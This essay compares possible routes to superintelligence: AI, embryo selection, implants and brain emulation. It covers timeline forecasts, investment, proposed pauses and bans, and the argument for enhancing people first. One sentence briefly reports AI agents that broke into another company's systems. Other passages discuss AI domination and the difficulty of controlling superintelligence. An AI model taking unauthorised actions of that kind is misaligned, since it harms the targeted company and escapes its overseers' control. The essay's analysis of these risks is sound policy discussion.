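Merger would also have to reach nearly everyone. If a million people became superintelligent and eight billion did not, the rest would face the same risks from them as from an AI, though it would help slightly that the superintelligent people had once been human. Merger could help people keep up with AI for a time, but it would protect them from domination only if they had already solved the problems of control and access that make AI dangerous.

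### Whether domination is part of the concept

A superintelligence outperforms people by definition. It would be likely to displace them if it were cheap and widely available and nobody restrained its use, though this would depend on economics and politics as well as on intelligence. To control people by force, an AI would need goals that conflict with theirs, reasons to seek power and the means to prevail, and it could be superintelligent without any of these.

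Definitions of superintelligence should therefore leave domination out, as DeepMind's does. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July fell far short of DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. Lawmakers may have good reasons to restrict both superintelligent systems and disobedient ones, but rules about how intelligent a system is would be separate from rules about what it does without authorisation.

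## Which route could arrive first this century

AI is much more likely than any human route to produce the first superintelligence this century. Developers can train a new model in months, while a child chosen as an embryo needs more than twenty years to become a researcher. The table compares the routes by the gain from each step, the time a step takes, whether its product can carry out the next step, and how far the route could raise intelligence.

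| Route | Gain from one step | Length of a step | Can the product take the next step? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | A more capable model | Months | Partly, since AI already does some AI research | Far above any brain |
| Many AI systems | More work done in parallel | Hours to weeks to add agents | Partly, for the same reason | Above whole research fields, if the agents work well together |
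| One round of embryo selection | A few IQ points | About 25 years | Only as an adult | Within the existing human range |
| Repeated selection or heavy editing | Perhaps dozens of IQ points, if the methods become safe | About 25 years | Only as an adult | Possibly above anyone who has lived, but at the speed of a brain |
| Brain implants | None shown in healthy people | Years for an implant, months for the connected AI | The AI might | That of the connected AI |
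| Whole brain emulation | A human mind in software, then faster or altered copies | Unknown for the first copy, perhaps days for later changes | Yes | Possibly as high as for other software |

Emulation would do well on every count once it worked, but nobody can yet make the first copy.

### A child selected in 2027

Suppose a couple choose an embryo in 2027 and their daughter is born early in 2028. She could begin research at 22, in 2050. If she and others like her improved the technique within two years, clinics could select embryos for a second generation in 2052, and those children would begin research in about 2075. A third generation would begin research at the end of the century.

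One round of embryo selection adds so little that a child would probably be only slightly cleverer than an unselected sibling. Larger gains would need methods that do not yet work in people. If iterated embryo selection became safe in 2040 and ten rounds took five years, the first children would be born in about 2046 and turn 22 in about 2068.

Forecasts for AI mostly give earlier dates, but they predict different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts two milestones in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). A "superhuman AI researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

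The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, defines its two milestones by sets of tests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023.

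| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date | Daughter's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | Unborn |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | Same | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Unborn |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a conversation test, exam questions and a video game | None | August 2028 | Under 1 |
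| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes harder tests and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 | 4 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 50% chance by 2047 | 19 |
| Superforecasters | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | 22 |
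| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 50% chance by 2116 | 88 |

All but the last of these dates fall in or before the year the daughter starts work. The experts' 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which they gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Multiplying that by one half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The AI Impacts dates depend heavily on wording, since the survey described nearly the same achievement in two ways and got answers 69 years apart.

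These forecasts describe something short of superintelligence in DeepMind's sense. Top-expert-dominating AI comes closest and might meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, but an AI that is better than each expert is far less capable than one that outperforms tens of thousands of them working together. Chalmers allowed decades between human-level AI and far superhuman AI. If AGI arrived in 2050 and superintelligence took another 30 years, two generations of selected children would be at work by 2080, but with gains of a few IQ points per generation, they would not be superintelligent.

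### Why forecasts moved in November

The AI Futures forecast relies heavily on METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Epoch's public index showed no comparable change up to September, perhaps because Anthropic had not released the models involved.

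If AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

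The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears because most of them use data from the same company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, that METR's own team disagreed on some points, and that the estimate covers "well specified tasks". Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but these were their own estimates, partly from informal polls.

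The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. At the end of 2025 it predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, discussed an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August, reported only slightly shorter timelines, but by November Lifland had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

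In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also distinguishes between when an AI system exists, when it changes the physical world and when people can no longer alter the outcome. Even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, the other two dates would remain uncertain.

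The other forecasts in the table predate METR's report, so some would probably give earlier dates if repeated now. The Forecasting Research Institute had already concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Even if the AI Futures dates are twenty years too early, human-level AI would arrive before the daughter began work.

### Money and effort

Investors have put far more money into AI than into the other routes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it for AI data centres. Merge Labs raised $250 million in January, equal to about three hours of that spending. Preventive, an American company studying how to edit embryos, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million.

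Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is nearly four times the highest estimate of what a complete map of a mouse brain would cost, $21.3 billion.

These sums exaggerate the difference somewhat, because much of the AI spending goes on computers to serve today's customers. A small laboratory could also make an important discovery in genetics. But an AI company can use extra money to train a larger model or run more experiments within months. A fertility company could study more genomes and serve more families, but it would still have to wait just as long for the children to grow up.

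### How one route feeds another

AI could help the human routes arrive sooner. Mapping a mouse brain would cost between $7.2 billion and $21.3 billion, but only $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion if AI could do nine-tenths of the error-checking at almost no cost. AI could also help identify which genetic variants affect the brain and design more accurate gene editors. It already interprets the signals from brain implants.

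These gains have limits. A model can propose thousands of edits in a day, but researchers still need evidence from living people that an edit is safe. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an ASI might not be able to upload human brains or cure ageing.

AI can already assist geneticists and neuroscientists. Enhanced people would also speed up AI, as Bostrom expected, but with present methods they could not start until about 2050. This difference in timing favours AI as the first route, though superintelligent AI might later help produce superintelligent people.

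### A long technical plateau

Genewein and colleagues accept that the present approach to AI may reach its natural limits by the end of this decade. That would change the order in which the routes arrive only if progress stopped short of human-level AI for a long time. In the example above, the first children of iterated selection would begin research in 2068, so a plateau that began in 2030 would have to last 38 years for them to start before AI improved again. The "AI winters" of the 1970s and around 1990, when funding fell, each lasted about a decade or less.

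A plateau would also help the human routes. Today's AI would probably keep getting cheaper to run, so laboratories could use large amounts of it to study genes and map brains. Genewein and colleagues call this spread of cheap automated thinking "cognitive industrialization". It would make repeated selection, editing or emulation more likely to work this century, but it would also help AI researchers find a way past the plateau.

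### A lasting halt to AI development

Governments could also change the order by stopping AI development. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of a research group, argues that a global pause on training more advanced models could last a decade or more. Under this proposal, factories would stop making chips suitable for training and produce only chips that run approved models. Some chips would have a particular model built into their circuits, which would make them impractical for training another.

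The plan depends on the chip supply chain having few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it relies on a single German company for their mirrors. The researchers concede that inspectors might never detect one computer training a small model, but going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

More efficient algorithms would weaken these controls over time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need only about five after ten years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But after ten years the daughter would be only nine, so a pause would have to last much longer to let enhanced people arrive first.

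The delays that companies have adopted or proposed are far shorter. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller experiments. He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A 90-day wait for each of the 49 generations in the earlier example of steady 10 per cent gains would add about 12 years.

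### What proposed bans cover

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

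The text accompanying the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI companies' goal of building a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The statement itself does not define the term or mention enhancing people, and its context is entirely about AI.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies that broke the law could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop such systems being built abroad.

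The definition changed between the announcement and the bill. The early summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the version unveiled on 23 September covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under this part of the definition, an AI must now be better than people rather than equal to them, but a slight advantage is enough, which is far short of DeepMind's standard. The bill also still covers AI that is able to disempower humanity.

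Neither the published summary nor the quoted definition restricts embryo selection, gene editing or drugs. An implant company could continue operating, but the AI connected to its device would have to comply. Emulation is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a copied human mind is an AI system.

When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". His administration has since agreed with six companies on voluntary controls that do not halt development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December the companies agreed to hire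 outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, instead of a ban. The limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", so successful human enhancement would permit more capable AI. OpenAI would measure AI partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but that measure has no obvious equivalent for a person's intelligence. Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

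### The case for enhancing people first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligent AI and suggest making people smarter in the meantime. They think controlling a superintelligence has to work the first time, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers are also prone to believe in plans that would fail. People more intelligent than anyone alive today might be better at recognising such plans, and so might eventually find one that worked.

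One advantage of human enhancement is that researchers could learn from failures. A faulty genetic treatment could seriously harm the people who received it, but others could stop using it. This argument for waiting for enhanced people before building superintelligent AI is strongest for those who already accept that building it by present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and much weaker for those who think developers can correct mistakes as AI improves.

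Bostrom's support for this order is more qualified. In his essay for The Conversation, he called enhancing people first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence, counting better institutions as well as genetic engineering as enhancement. He accepted that this would make AI arrive somewhat sooner, and he did not make his support conditional on a halt.

The halt matters because enhanced researchers could speed up AI development as well as safety research. Suppose it would take today's researchers 30 years to build superintelligent AI and 40 years to learn how to control it. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, the AI would arrive in 15 years and the means of control in 20. The dangerous gap would shrink from ten years to five, but the AI would still come first. Enhancement would reverse the order only if it sped up safety research more than AI development,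 or made people more willing to wait. A halt that applied only to AI development would give safety researchers time to finish.

The halt would probably have to last until at least 2050 to allow for one generation of enhanced researchers, and until about 2075 for two, unless gene editing came to work in adult brains. By then, some of the people who agreed to the halt would have retired or died.

Enforcement would have to be strict throughout the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring should begin at about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that concern the researchers writing in Mint. A low threshold accounts for the possibility that algorithms will become more efficient, but it requires inspectors to check many more laboratories and businesses. Enhanced people might also be better at inventing efficient algorithms,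 which would make the halt harder to maintain just as the first enhanced people began work.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make people safer, because they might understand a danger better and still have reasons to take the risk, such as profit, ambition or fear of a rival country. Some people at leading AI companies already consider the risk extreme. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the ban in a personal capacity, told reporters that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". If competition keeps companies building AI, cleverer researchers could make that competition faster.

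Someone can consistently believe that AI will almost certainly come first and that it would be better if enhanced people did, because the first belief depends on technology, money and whether governments act, and the second on how dangerous each route seems and how fairly its benefits would spread. Governments that favour Bostrom's order but cannot sustain a halt to AI development for decades could still pursue the other part of his proposal, better institutions. These could help the adults already overseeing AI, without waiting for enhanced children to grow up.
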